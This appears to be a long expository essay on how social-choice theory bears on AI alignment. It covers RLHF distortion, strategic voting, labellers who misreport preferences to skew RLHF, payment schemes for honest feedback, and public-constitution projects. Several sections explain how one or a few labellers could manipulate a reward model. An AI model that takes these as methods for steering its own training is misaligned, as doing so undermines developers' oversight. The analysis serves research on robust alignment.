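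More data of the same kind cannot fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons sometimes fail to reveal which output has the highest average benefit. But they do not think designers should always follow the strongest feelings, because serving a few people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

To calculate how bad the loss can get, Gölz and colleagues divided the average benefit of the best possible choice by the average benefit of the choice a rule makes, and looked for the worst case. Theorists call this ratio *distortion*. It is 5 if the best choice would have given people five times as much benefit as the rule's choice. Gölz and colleagues assumed that benefits range from 0 to 1 and that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry formula, where a number η sets how reliably they pick what they value more. At η = 10, a person picks an option that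 is better by 0.1 about 73% of the time.

When η is large, the worst-case distortion of standard RLHF is at least about η and grows no faster than η². These figures are for training without the penalty that developers normally use to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. No rule that uses one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below about η/2, and the maximal lottery achieves this. Reliable answers make the problem worse because people who always pick their favourite give the same answer whether they care a little or a lot. When people waver over close calls, the split in their answers gives a clue to how much they care.

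These worst cases come from Gölz and colleagues' search for the most unfavourable set of preferences. They do not predict the loss in an ordinary system, but they are a reason to consider lotteries. *Nash learning from human feedback* brings the maximal lottery into training by looking for a model whose outputs no rival model's outputs would beat on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), among other works, develops the connection. The maximal lottery can handle cycles, which a single list of scores cannot represent. It ignores exact duplicates, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can still affect it. It also follows a bare majority whenever there is a pairwise-majority winner, so it would leave out the Pell Grant too.

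Asking better questions could help more. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent public and one split evenly between two passionate camps both produce a 50–50 result. In some models, asking each person for two comparisons, or for the best of three outputs, is enough to tell them apart. How long someone takes to answer may also show how strongly they feel. But these results depend on assumptions about how people's preferences vary, and the two-comparison method requires the developer to keep each person's answers together.

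Siththaranjan and colleagues' own fix is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each output, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested it on comparisons in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on all the pairs scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of a set of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. When the researchers judged each output by the low end of its range, one version of their model did so for only 13%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Judging by the low end is close to putting the worst-off first, and it can similarly reject an answer that helps most people because a few would strongly object.

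### An early complete system

In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a scheme in which a program learns each voter's preferences and a voting rule decides new dilemmas. It was an early attempt to go all the way from people's answers to a machine's decisions. Conitzer (2023) recounts that in 2017 he and his colleagues suggested that models of several people could vote on an AI's options, and asked which voting rule to use. Noothigattu and colleagues gave one answer, using choices that about 1.3 million people had made on the Moral Machine website.

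The system averaged the weights it had learned for each voter to make one model of the whole group. The researchers proved that, in a new dilemma, every voting rule in a family that includes the Borda count would pick the option this average model scored highest.

The choice of rule seems harmless here only because averaging the weights has already combined the voters. Suppose 60 people give a weight of +1 to sparing the young and 40 give it −2. The average is −0.2, so when two groups differ only in age, the system favours the old, although a majority disagrees. The size of a weight partly reflects how consistently someone follows a principle, so people who apply it without exceptions get more influence than people who hesitate. Designers might be happy with that, but they would have to defend it as a choice about whose views count for more, which a reader who looked only at the voting rule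 would miss.

### Picking a rule for its result

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, agree with Seth Baum that choosing how to combine people's judgements is a moral decision, and add that a learned model can hide that decision. The health official can also choose a rule to get policy B and then defend the choice on principle.

Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) explain in *Axiomatic Choice* why this is deceptive. A rule determines the result for every possible set of ballots, not just the ones cast. If the official would have switched to the Borda count had that favoured B, her real rule was "whatever gives B", even though she announced the pairwise-majority winner. People who see only the ballots and the result cannot detect this, because pairwise majority would have given the same result from those ballots.

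An honest designer can mislead people in the same way. Abramowitz and Mattei discuss a rule that chooses the pairwise-majority winner if there is one, and otherwise uses the Borda count. Suppose there is no pairwise-majority winner, so the rule chooses the Borda winner. It would be false to tell a supporter of the Borda count that the designers used her rule, because they would have dropped it if the ballots had produced a pairwise-majority winner. She has lost something only if she cares about the method and not just about who won.

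If the official has to publish the rule before anyone votes, she can't choose it to suit the ballots. She should also specify in advance how the system will weight and group people, what counts as a duplicate, how it will break ties, and whether it will reduce disagreements to majority votes, since each of these can change the winner. An outsider also needs to be able to run the published rule on the ballots and get the same result.

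Publishing the rule early helps less if she already knows roughly how people will vote. A poll of the same hundred people would have told her that pairwise majority favours B, and she could have committed to that rule months ahead, sincerely and with a good argument for it. A rule that will apply to many future questions is harder to choose for its outcome, because the rule that gets her the kidney policy she wants may produce a result she opposes on the next issue. She could also let somebody who has not seen the poll choose the rule, or agree to publish the result under several rules, which in the kidney vote would show the public three different winners.

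Training a chatbot gives designers more chances to choose the rule after seeing its results. A company can train several reward models on the same comparisons, with different weights or ways of handling disagreement, and release the chatbot whose answers it likes best. There are good engineering reasons to try several versions, but unless the company says beforehand how it will choose between them, its own preferences decide which way of combining people's answers is used.

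## When participants answer strategically

Publishing the rule before the vote prevents the health official from choosing it to suit the ballots, but it also lets voters work out how to gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose she announces a Borda count, which C wins if everybody is honest. The 33 people who rank the policies B, C, A want B to win, and they can lower C's score by falsely ranking it last. Each false ballot moves one point from C to A.

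| People who falsely put C last | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 102 | 115 | C |
| 14 | 97 | 102 | 101 | B |
| 18 | 101 | 102 | 97 | B |
| 20 | 103 | 102 | 95 | A |
| 33 | 116 | 102 | 82 | A |

B wins if 14 to 18 of the 33 lie. If 20 or more lie, the winner is A, the policy all 33 like least.

Nobody in the group can do this alone, because one false ballot only cuts C's lead over B from 13 points to 12. The group would need a good forecast of everyone else's votes and a way to decide who lies. If each of the 33 tossed a coin to decide whether to lie, B would win about 61% of the time, but A would win about 15%. Other voters could also retaliate. With 16 liars, B has 102 points and A and C have 99 each. If two of the 18 people who rank C, B, A then put B last, A wins with 101 points, even though those two also like A least.

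In this vote, fewer people need to lie to change the result under the other rules. Under first-choice voting, A wins by one vote if everyone is honest, but two of B's supporters can vote for C, which they prefer to A, and C then wins with 35 votes. Another rule picks the pairwise-majority winner and uses the Borda count if there isn't one. Honest ballots elect B under this rule. If two of the people who rank C, B, A put B last instead, A beats B by 51 to 49. No policy then beats both its rivals, so the rule uses the Borda count, which elects C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests pairwise-majority rules as a defence because they are less manipulable than Borda-like averaging. That may be true in general, but two people could change the result in a vote this close.

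### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that a cleverer voting rule cannot solve the problem. Their theorem covers any rule that meets three conditions:

- It takes a ranking from each voter and picks a single winner without using chance.
- It accepts every possible ranking.
- At least three options can win, depending on the ballots.

Any such rule is either a dictatorship, in which the same voter always gets her favourite however the others vote, or open to strategic reporting, which means that for at least one set of ballots, a voter would get a result she prefers by misstating her ranking.

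The original proofs used Arrow's theorem. Given a strategyproof rule, one can build a group ranking by moving each pair of options in turn to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and seeing which one wins. That ranking meets Arrow's other conditions, so it must have a dictator. Barberà and Peleg later found another proof, which is easier to follow with two voters, Ann and Ben, and the three kidney policies.

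1. Once Ann has filled in her ballot, Ben can still bring about certain results by varying his own. Call these results his menu. If the rule is strategyproof, an honest ballot must always get Ben his favourite item on the menu. One can also show that the menu depends only on which policy Ann puts first, and always includes that policy.
2. Suppose Ann puts A first and this leaves Ben a menu of A and B, but not C. Let Ann's true ranking be A, C, B and Ben's C, B, A. Ben cannot get C, so he gets B, which Ann likes least.
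3. If Ann had falsely put C first, both voters would have had C at the top and C would have won. She prefers C to B, so she gains by lying, and the rule is not strategyproof after all.
4. Ben's menu must therefore contain either Ann's favourite alone or every policy. A similar argument shows that it cannot switch between the two from one of Ann's ballots to another. If it only ever contains her favourite, Ann is the dictator, and if it always contains everything, Ben is.

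Gibbard's own version covers any way of collecting answers, so it applies to ratings even though Arrow's theorem does not. Someone whose honest ratings are 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C should raise B to 10 if the real contest is between B and C, and lower it to 0 if the contest is between A and B, so her best answer depends on what other people do. In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. A strategyproof rule of this kind must be a random mixture of rules in which only one person's ballot matters and rules in which only two options can win.

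### Rules that remove the incentive

With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. But somebody has to cut the list to two options, and in the kidney vote that person can decide whether B or C wins. Holding a series of two-way votes does not help either, because the theorem applies to the whole series if any of three policies can still win.

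A random ballot is also strategyproof. Your ballot has no effect unless the organisers draw it, and then it decides the result, so you may as well put your true favourite first. Gibbard showed that no other rule is strategyproof, treats all voters equally, and never picks an option that everybody likes less than some other option. He also thought that a random ballot "leaves too much to chance". In the kidney vote, the most likely winner would be policy A, which 51 people rank last. An AI that makes many decisions could draw a new ballot for each one, and across a thousand kidneys it would use each policy about equally often. Patients might think it unfair that the policy changed from one kidney to the next.

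Another solution works when the options lie along a line. Suppose five people each rate how cautious a self-driving car should be, from 0 to 10, and the person who wants 8 says 10.

| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 5.4 | 5 |

Exaggerating brings the mean closer to the setting she wants but doesn't change the median. She could move the median only by reporting less than 5, which would make the car less cautious. Nobody else can gain by lying either, as long as each person likes a setting less the further it is from her ideal in either direction. Hervé Moulin analysed rules of this kind in 1980. With the mean, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. If all five do, they might report 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The mean is still 5, but the designers would wrongly think there were two extreme camps.

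The three kidney policies do not fit on a line, because each is somebody's last choice and nobody would rank the middle policy on a line last. Designers choosing several settings can take the median of each one separately, provided that people's views on one setting don't depend on the others. Even a slight dependence can make the dictatorship result apply again, for example if one passenger wants longer braking distances only when the car drives fast.

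### What one labeller can do to RLHF

A labeller who understands that RLHF ranks outputs much as a Borda count does has the same incentive as the kidney voters. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out how much she could achieve. In their model, *k* labellers each compare *n* pairs of answers. Every answer has measurable features, and a labeller's benefit from it is a weighted sum of those features. Honest labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their true weights, while a strategic labeller answers the same pairs as if she had different weights. The developer estimates everyone's weights and picks the behaviour with the highest average benefit.

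Suppose Ann cares only about politeness and Ben only about accuracy. Answer *a* has half a unit of each, while answer *b* has three quarters of a unit of politeness and no accuracy. If both report honestly, *a* totals 1 and *b* totals 0.75, so the developer picks *a*. If Ann pretends to dislike accuracy as much as she likes politeness, *a*'s total falls to 0.5 and *b* wins. In a variant of this example, Ann can also manipulate a method that puts the worst-off labeller first, because her pretended dislike makes her look worst-off.

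With more labellers, one of them can ruin the result for everyone else. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, scaled to 100 labellers, 99 people care mildly about accuracy, each with a weight of 1, and the system accepts weights up to 99. Ann cares only about humour. Answer *a* is accurate. Answer *b* is inaccurate and has only a trace of humour, but it is full of semicolons, which nobody cares about. Ann labels as if she cared only about semicolons, with a weight of 99. If *b* scores very slightly higher on semicolons than *a* does on accuracy, the developer picks *b*. Ann gains a trace of humour, and everyone else loses nearly all the benefit they could have had.

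Ann can claim such a large weight by answering with near-perfect consistency, because the formula treats consistency as strength of feeling. But the example also works only if the preferences of the other 99 people are so weak that one person at the maximum weight can outweigh them all. If the developer capped every weight at 1, her lie would have almost no effect, but the cap would also discount the preferences of anyone who really did care that much.

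### The price of being fully strategyproof

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labellers, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit in the worst case, or 1% with 100 labellers. They prove this by turning an election into an RLHF problem.

1. Each candidate becomes an answer with a feature of its own. Each voter becomes a labeller who gets a benefit of 1 from her first choice, just under 1 from her second, and almost nothing from the rest.
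2. If an RLHF method is strategyproof on these problems, it gives a strategyproof voting rule. By the theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, that rule must be a dictatorship, a choice between two fixed options, or a random mixture of such rules.
3. There are preferences for which all of these do badly. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, while all ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. The shared answer would give a total benefit of 9.9. A random ballot always picks somebody's favourite, for a total of 1. A rule with two fixed options will probably miss the shared answer if there are many answers to choose from.

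More data would not help, because the argument holds even if the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly. But the argument assumes that any set of preferences is possible, and that an answer can please one person while having nothing in common with the answers that please others. Real answers share features, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use this to get a better result.

### Taking the median of each feature

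In the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs* method, the developer uses each labeller's comparisons to calculate a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of that labeller's weights, with a margin of error. She then takes the median weight for each feature, works out the lowest score each possible behaviour could have within the margins of error, and chooses the behaviour whose lowest score is highest.

The method relies on the strong assumption that the AI's average behaviour can combine any amount of one feature with any amount of another. If so, the best behaviour has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one, whatever the size of the weights. In effect, a majority vote decides whether there should be more or less of each feature, and a vote between two options is strategyproof. Ann can no longer get more politeness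 by pretending to dislike accuracy, because the two are decided separately. In the earlier example they were linked, since the developer had only two answers to choose from and the more polite one was less accurate. Real features conflict too, since no answer can be both as short and as thorough as possible.

With perfect estimates, the method is exactly strategyproof. With real data, errors can change the sign of a median, and a labeller might exploit that. Leaving out a constant and some logarithms, the most she can gain is

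κ√(d/n)

where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons she makes. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The factor κ is small when her comparisons cover the full range of behaviour the AI might adopt. Guarantees for ordinary RLHF only require good data about the best behaviour, but a lie could push the AI towards any behaviour at all.

The benefit lost by using this method is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), again leaving out constants, logarithms and a coverage factor. Adding labellers shrinks the first term but increases the second. To keep the second term steady, a developer who doubles the number of labellers needs four times as many comparisons from each.

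The first term is too optimistic for some populations. It assumes that the median of people's weights approaches the mean as more people take part, but Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof requires only that extreme weights be rare, which doesn't guarantee this when opinion is lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, most users lose a little and a few gain a lot, so the median is −1 and the mean is +1.2. Recruiting more people of the same kind won't close that gap, and the median method would leave the grant out.

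Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask which ways of combining them are strategyproof. They find that a method is strategyproof exactly when it offers each person a menu of possible AI behaviours that depends only on other people's reports, and gives her the one she likes best. One such method takes a separate majority vote on every pair of answers the AI will have to choose between. It counts only which answer each person prefers, so nobody gains by exaggerating, but it would also leave out the Pell Grant.

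A random ballot also passes their test, and they prove that a single model can reproduce its average effects. Ordinary RLHF produces such a model in one special case, where labellers make no random errors, each person supplies the same share of the labels for every question, and the model picks answers in the proportions it has learned from people's choices. A model that always gives the highest-scoring answer loses this protection against strategic answers.

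### Paying for honest answers

Economists often deal with misreporting by changing what people stand to gain. Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism*, each person pays for the loss her report causes everyone else. Suppose an assistant can write in style X or style Y. Ann would pay $10 to have X, and Ben and Cat together would pay $7 to have Y. X wins, and Ann pays $7, which is what the other two lose. If she had claimed $20, she would still have paid $7. If X were worth only $5 to her, she could win by claiming $10, but she would pay $7 for something worth $5 to her. She therefore never gains by misreporting.

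*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies the idea to systems that learn from comparisons, since people often find it easier to say which of two outcomes they prefer than to put a number on either. But two people who cooperate can defeat VCG payments. Suppose Ann and Dan would each pay only $1 for X but both claim $10, so X wins. Without Ann's claim, Dan's $10 would still have beaten Ben and Cat's $7, so Ann caused no loss and pays nothing. Dan pays nothing for the same reason. One person with two accounts could also do this.

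Even when nobody cheats, VCG payments give more influence to people with more money, which conflicts with the fairness argument for consulting everybody. People with protected values may also refuse to name a price. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that settling a payment with each mobile user for each query is costly. It proposes adjusting each worker's weight over time instead, so that dishonest workers lose influence rather than money. That makes sense for a navigation app such as Waze, where it soon becomes clear whether a road was blocked. On a question of values, nothing later shows who was right, and a system that judged people by their agreement with others would take influence away from people in the minority.

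*Peer prediction* schemes pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's, so they don't need a correct answer to check against. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several that could be used for AI feedback. The simplest pays two labellers when they agree, which tempts anyone with an unusual opinion to give the answer they think the majority would give. Another, the *Bayesian truth serum*, also asks people to predict how others will answer, and pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. In theory, people who hold an opinion give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't, so honest answers pay best.

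The classical guarantee for peer prediction requires everyone to start with the same beliefs about how likely each answer is. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate language models, calls this unrealistic assumption the biggest barrier to practical use, and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for it. The form of payment can also cause problems. A scheme may give honest people the highest average score, but if only scores above some threshold earn a bonus, a risky lie might be the better bet. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) finds that no existing scheme naturally rules this out without strong assumptions, and proposes one that does for questions with two possible answers.

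All these peer-prediction guarantees assume that participants care about their pay and not about what the AI does afterwards. A labeller who earns a few cents per comparison and strongly wants a chatbot to share her politics may think that influencing it is worth losing the bonus.

### How people behave when they know an AI is learning

Experiments suggest that people will give up money to influence an AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing, so anyone who only wanted money would accept any offer. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. In five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, those participants rejected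 unfair offers more often, even when they would never benefit from the AI's training. They kept doing so after the researchers told them that their answers would no longer train anything. The sums were small, with payouts of $1 to $6 according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

This may be something simpler than strategic reporting. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reversed the roles, so that participants trained an AI that would respond to their proposals in a later session. A calculating player would accept unfair offers, because that earns money now and teaches the AI to accept unfair offers later. Participants rejected them instead. They seem to have acted on a sense of fairness, without working out how to profit from the training. Their answers may also have been honest. Someone who accepts a bad offer in private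 but teaches a machine to refuse it may be showing the machine what she thinks is right, like the environmentalist who drives fast but fills in her questionnaire sincerely.

Some people who use recommendation systems act strategically. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment with a custom-built music player, which tested how users respond to incentives and to information about the algorithm. In a survey, nearly half of the participants said they already adapt their behaviour to steer such systems outside the experiment. Some ignore content they like so that they won't get too much of it later. They are trying to influence only their own recommendations, not a system that serves everybody, but they do consider what an algorithm will learn from their behaviour.

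Voters do the same in elections. Germans cast one vote for a party and another for a local candidate, so researchers can estimate how many people abandon a candidate with no chance. The estimates are around 30%, and around 45% in one contentious year. In Hungary's 2018 election, several websites told opposition supporters which candidate was best placed to win in each district, and about a quarter of opposition voters followed the advice. The 33 kidney voters would need similar guidance, but some of them would have to be told to answer honestly.

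None of these studies observed annotators training a commercial chatbot. Annotators who lie would be hard to catch, since a false label looks just like a sincere but unusual opinion. Many annotators, though, may not have firm enough opinions to lie about. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped participants' choices between two unfamiliar texts, and they didn't notice 91% of the swaps. People who can't tell which text they preferred are unlikely to be planning to deceive. This is less reassuring about annotators who want to advance a cause, because they need firm views only on the few questions that matter to them.

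### Large groups that know little

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that, for some set of ballots, a voter can gain by lying. It doesn't establish how often such ballots occur or whether anyone would recognise the opportunity. In a vote among a million people, one ballot almost never decides the result. Annotators also rarely know how the developer will clean and weight their labels, or what other annotators have said. Without that information, an annotator who puts a popular rival last, as B's supporters did under the Borda count, could easily help elect the option she likes least.

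Exaggeration, by contrast, takes very little knowledge. The person who wanted the car's caution set at 8 gains by reporting 10 whenever the mean would otherwise fall short of 8. Similarly, an annotator who finds a chatbot reckless can pick the more cautious answer every time, even when she prefers the other one, without knowing what anyone else has chosen. People who don't know others' answers can therefore manipulate methods that average weights or ratings much more easily than they can manipulate a Borda count among many voters. The economists Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki simulated elections using a poll from France's 2007 presidential race and found that adding up ratings was the most vulnerable to manipulation of the rules they tried. The least vulnerable was their own rule, which relies on median grades, so they weren't neutral judges.

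The groups that train AI can be small. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, so the average contractor supplied about 2.5% of the labels, and four friends among them could have supplied a tenth. An organised campaign among the users of a popular chatbot could also give its members the knowledge and coordination they lack individually.

The organisers can make strategic reporting harder by keeping the running totals secret until voting closes. They can still publish the counting rule, which voters need to know, and publishing it keeps the organisers honest. If the health service does this, the 33 supporters of policy B will have to guess how far behind they are, unless they have a good opinion poll.

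## Carrying the result into the AI system

Suppose the health service holds an honest Borda count and policy C wins. The public has decided that each kidney should go to the sickest patient, but software can't act on that until somebody defines "sickest". It could mean the patient with the worst kidney function or the one most likely to die within a year, and these may be different people. The official could also add a condition that the patient must be likely to live ten more years after the operation, since a transplant that soon fails helps nobody. Few people would object, yet the condition makes policy C more like policy B, the one she wanted. She has changed the outcome after the count, without altering the ballots, the questions or the voting rule.

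### Four routes from result to behaviour

Developers can write the result down as principles and train the system to follow them. In *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using a principle, and rewrites it. Later it compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace human labels in training a reward model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this method is more transparent than ordinary RLHF, because the public can read and debate a list of principles but cannot see why crowdworkers preferred one answer to another.

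Ordinary RLHF trains a reward model directly on people's comparisons, so nobody has to write the values down. Developers can also keep collecting ratings from users after release and use them in the next round of training, so the combined result is never final.

The remaining route is to use a voting rule for each decision while the system runs. Conitzer describes a version called *virtual democracy*, in which the votes come from learned models of the participants, as in Noothigattu and colleagues' scheme. The system works without stated general principles, so nobody needs to derive them from the result.

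The choice of route can change the decision even if nobody's views change. Suppose a food bank should send a donation to a charity only if the charity is both close enough and needy enough, and three people judge one case.

| | Close enough? | Needy enough? | Send the food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cat | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

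A system that takes the majority's view on each question sends the food, but one that lets models of Ann, Ben and Cat vote on the decision does not. Conitzer shows a similar paradox for trade-offs between harms. Combining people's views on separate attributes, such as global warming and energy dependence, can give a different answer from combining their views on whole activities.

### Two systems that put the choice to a vote

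*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test of virtual democracy with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and delivers it to other organisations. Donors, volunteer drivers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each helped to build models of their preferences, using features such as travel distance, local poverty and the time since an organisation's last donation. For each new donation, the models ranked the possible recipients and a Borda count combined the rankings. The participants discussed how much each group's vote should count, and gave the most weight to the staff.

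The system only recommended recipients to the charity. A human dispatcher saw the highest-ranked organisations and made the final choice. This is a sensible precaution, since a dispatcher may know that a church hall is closed that day. But she could also overrule the vote whenever she disliked the result, and the charity would need a log of her choices to detect a pattern.

The researchers made more of the decisions in the kidney-exchange project that Conitzer worked on with Freedman and colleagues. They first asked people which patient attributes ought to matter, then reduced the answers to three attributes with two possible values each. Online workers then compared patients with the eight resulting profiles, and the researchers used their choices to score each profile.

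The scores only broke ties between equally large sets of transplants, so the public's preferences could never reduce the number of transplants. This restriction protected patients, but the participants had not voted for it. The researchers had decided to put saving more people first. They tested the method on simulated exchanges, so it affected no real patients.

Conitzer and his colleagues also asked how designers should remove "bias, prejudice, and confusion" from people's judgements before combining them. Most people would want a system to ignore a preference for patients of one race. But someone has to decide which other preferences are prejudices, and a designer who dislikes the public's view of heavy drinkers could call that view a prejudice too.

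### A constitution from the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the process. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 each, so most of them voted on only a small part of the list.

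The organisers supplied 21 starting statements so that the first participants would have something to vote on. Starting statements also show people what kind of answer the organisers expect. The organisers removed submitted statements that were hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or technically impossible to carry out. Most moderation of this kind is uncontroversial, but what counts as "technically impossible" depends on the developer's own judgement of what its system could do.

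*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process was a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right, though Polis can also sort participants into groups with similar voting patterns and look for statements that every group supports. Polis measures this support with *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the fractions of each group that agree with a statement. Suppose 70 people fall into one group and 30 into another, and they vote on two statements.

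| | Group of 70 | Group of 30 | Everyone | Group-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 95% | 40% | 78.5% | 0.38 |
| Statement Y | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |

Statement X wins a simple count, but statement Y wins on group-aware consensus. Group-aware consensus gives minorities some protection, but it tends to leave out the questions that divide people. A chatbot still has to answer those questions, so its answers will reflect its earlier training and its developer's other choices.

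The organisers then turned the successful statements into a constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test such documents, notes that they grouped and rewrote the statements by hand. According to the contributions list in Huang and colleagues' paper, the four people who had led and designed the project did this together, and one of them also led the training and evaluation. Small research teams often work this way, but it means that no one independent of the designers was involved in turning the public's votes into the final text.

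Merging statements can change how much each idea counts. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its model draws one principle at a time during training rather than consulting the whole list. Suppose a list has ten statements, four of which ask for impartiality in different words. If each is equally likely to be drawn, impartiality comes up in 40% of draws. If an editor merges the four into one, seven statements remain and impartiality's share falls to 14%. But keeping duplicates would let anyone gain influence by submitting the same idea many times.

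The wording of a principle also affects how well a model follows it. *C3AI* found that models trained on a constitution followed prohibitions well but struggled with principles that told them what to do. Anthropic's participants tended to describe good behaviour, so an editor who rewrote "be impartial" as "do not take sides" might have made the principle more effective without appearing to change its meaning.

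Anthropic trained one research model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

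Anthropic used much less of the public's text in a product. When it released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said Claude's constitution now included one principle from the exercise, about understanding and accommodating people with disabilities. The participants could not make Anthropic adopt the rest.

### Who applies the principles

Even if nobody has manipulated a list of principles, someone still has to apply it and decide which principles take priority when they conflict. In an example from Buyl and colleagues, a tired user who can't concentrate asks a chatbot what is wrong. One principle is to be accurate, another is to refer people to experts, and a third is to avoid making patients anxious. Listing depression, diabetes and a brain tumour might satisfy the first principle but would frighten the user, while telling her to relax and get more sleep might keep her from seeing a doctor.

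To measure how often this happens, Buyl and colleagues took two public datasets in which people had chosen the safer or better of two chatbot answers. They used the 21 starting statements from Collective Constitutional AI as their principles, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which answer each principle favoured, if either. They sorted every pair of answers into three types:

- In *consensus*, at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
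- In *conflict*, some principles favour one answer and some the other.
- In *indifference*, no principle favours either answer.

Between 15% and 20% of the pairs were in conflict. A developer can't solve this just by revising the principles, because adding more reduces indifference but is likely to create new conflicts, while narrowing them reduces conflict but leaves more cases that no principle covers.

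Buyl and colleagues then used the conflicts to work out each judge's priorities. If a judge sides with "avoid harm" over "be helpful" in 73 of 100 conflicts between the two, "avoid harm" scores one point higher than "be helpful", as in the Bradley–Terry model. In Anthropic's dataset, human annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and low priority to obedience and free speech. That partly reflects the data, which Anthropic had collected to make its models less harmful.

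The table compares several judges on that dataset. The last column shows the percentage of principle pairs that each judge ranked in the opposite order from the human annotators, so a judge whose ranking was unrelated to theirs would score about 50%.

| Judge | Went against a consensus | Ranked principles differently |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 14.3% |
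| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3 chatbot after RLHF | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| Mistral chatbot after RLHF | 9.1% | 43.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 35.1% |

The reward models learned the annotators' priorities fairly well, but the chatbots trained on those reward models did not. Both chatbots were about as far from the annotators' priorities after RLHF as before it. However, Buyl and colleagues measured a chatbot's priorities by asking it which of two answers was better, and a small model may judge answers poorly but still write the kind its training rewarded. GPT-4o's near-perfect agreement with the consensus is no achievement, since its own judgments determined the consensus.

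Buyl and colleagues call it "arbitrary" when annotators go against a consensus, and warn that developers may practise "alignment-washing", a show of ethics without substance. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats the same cases as misreading or ignoring the text. Both descriptions seem too harsh on the human annotators, who had never seen these 21 principles. Anthropic had largely told them to use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The 28.9% is better interpreted as evidence that a short list of principles, as GPT-4o applies it, omits much of what people care about. A developer who replaced the annotators with that list would change the outcome in those cases, and could truthfully say that every principle had come from a public process.

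### OpenAI's consultation

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* sets out how its models should behave. By February 2025, OpenAI had run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and some proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a further exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

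Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the requests and generated the answers, then had an AI model rank the same answers by the Model Spec and compared the two sets of rankings. They agreed about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, random ranking would have scored 50%, so 80% is good but not overwhelming. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had also learned from human preferences earlier in its training, so some of the agreement may have come from that rather than from the Model Spec.

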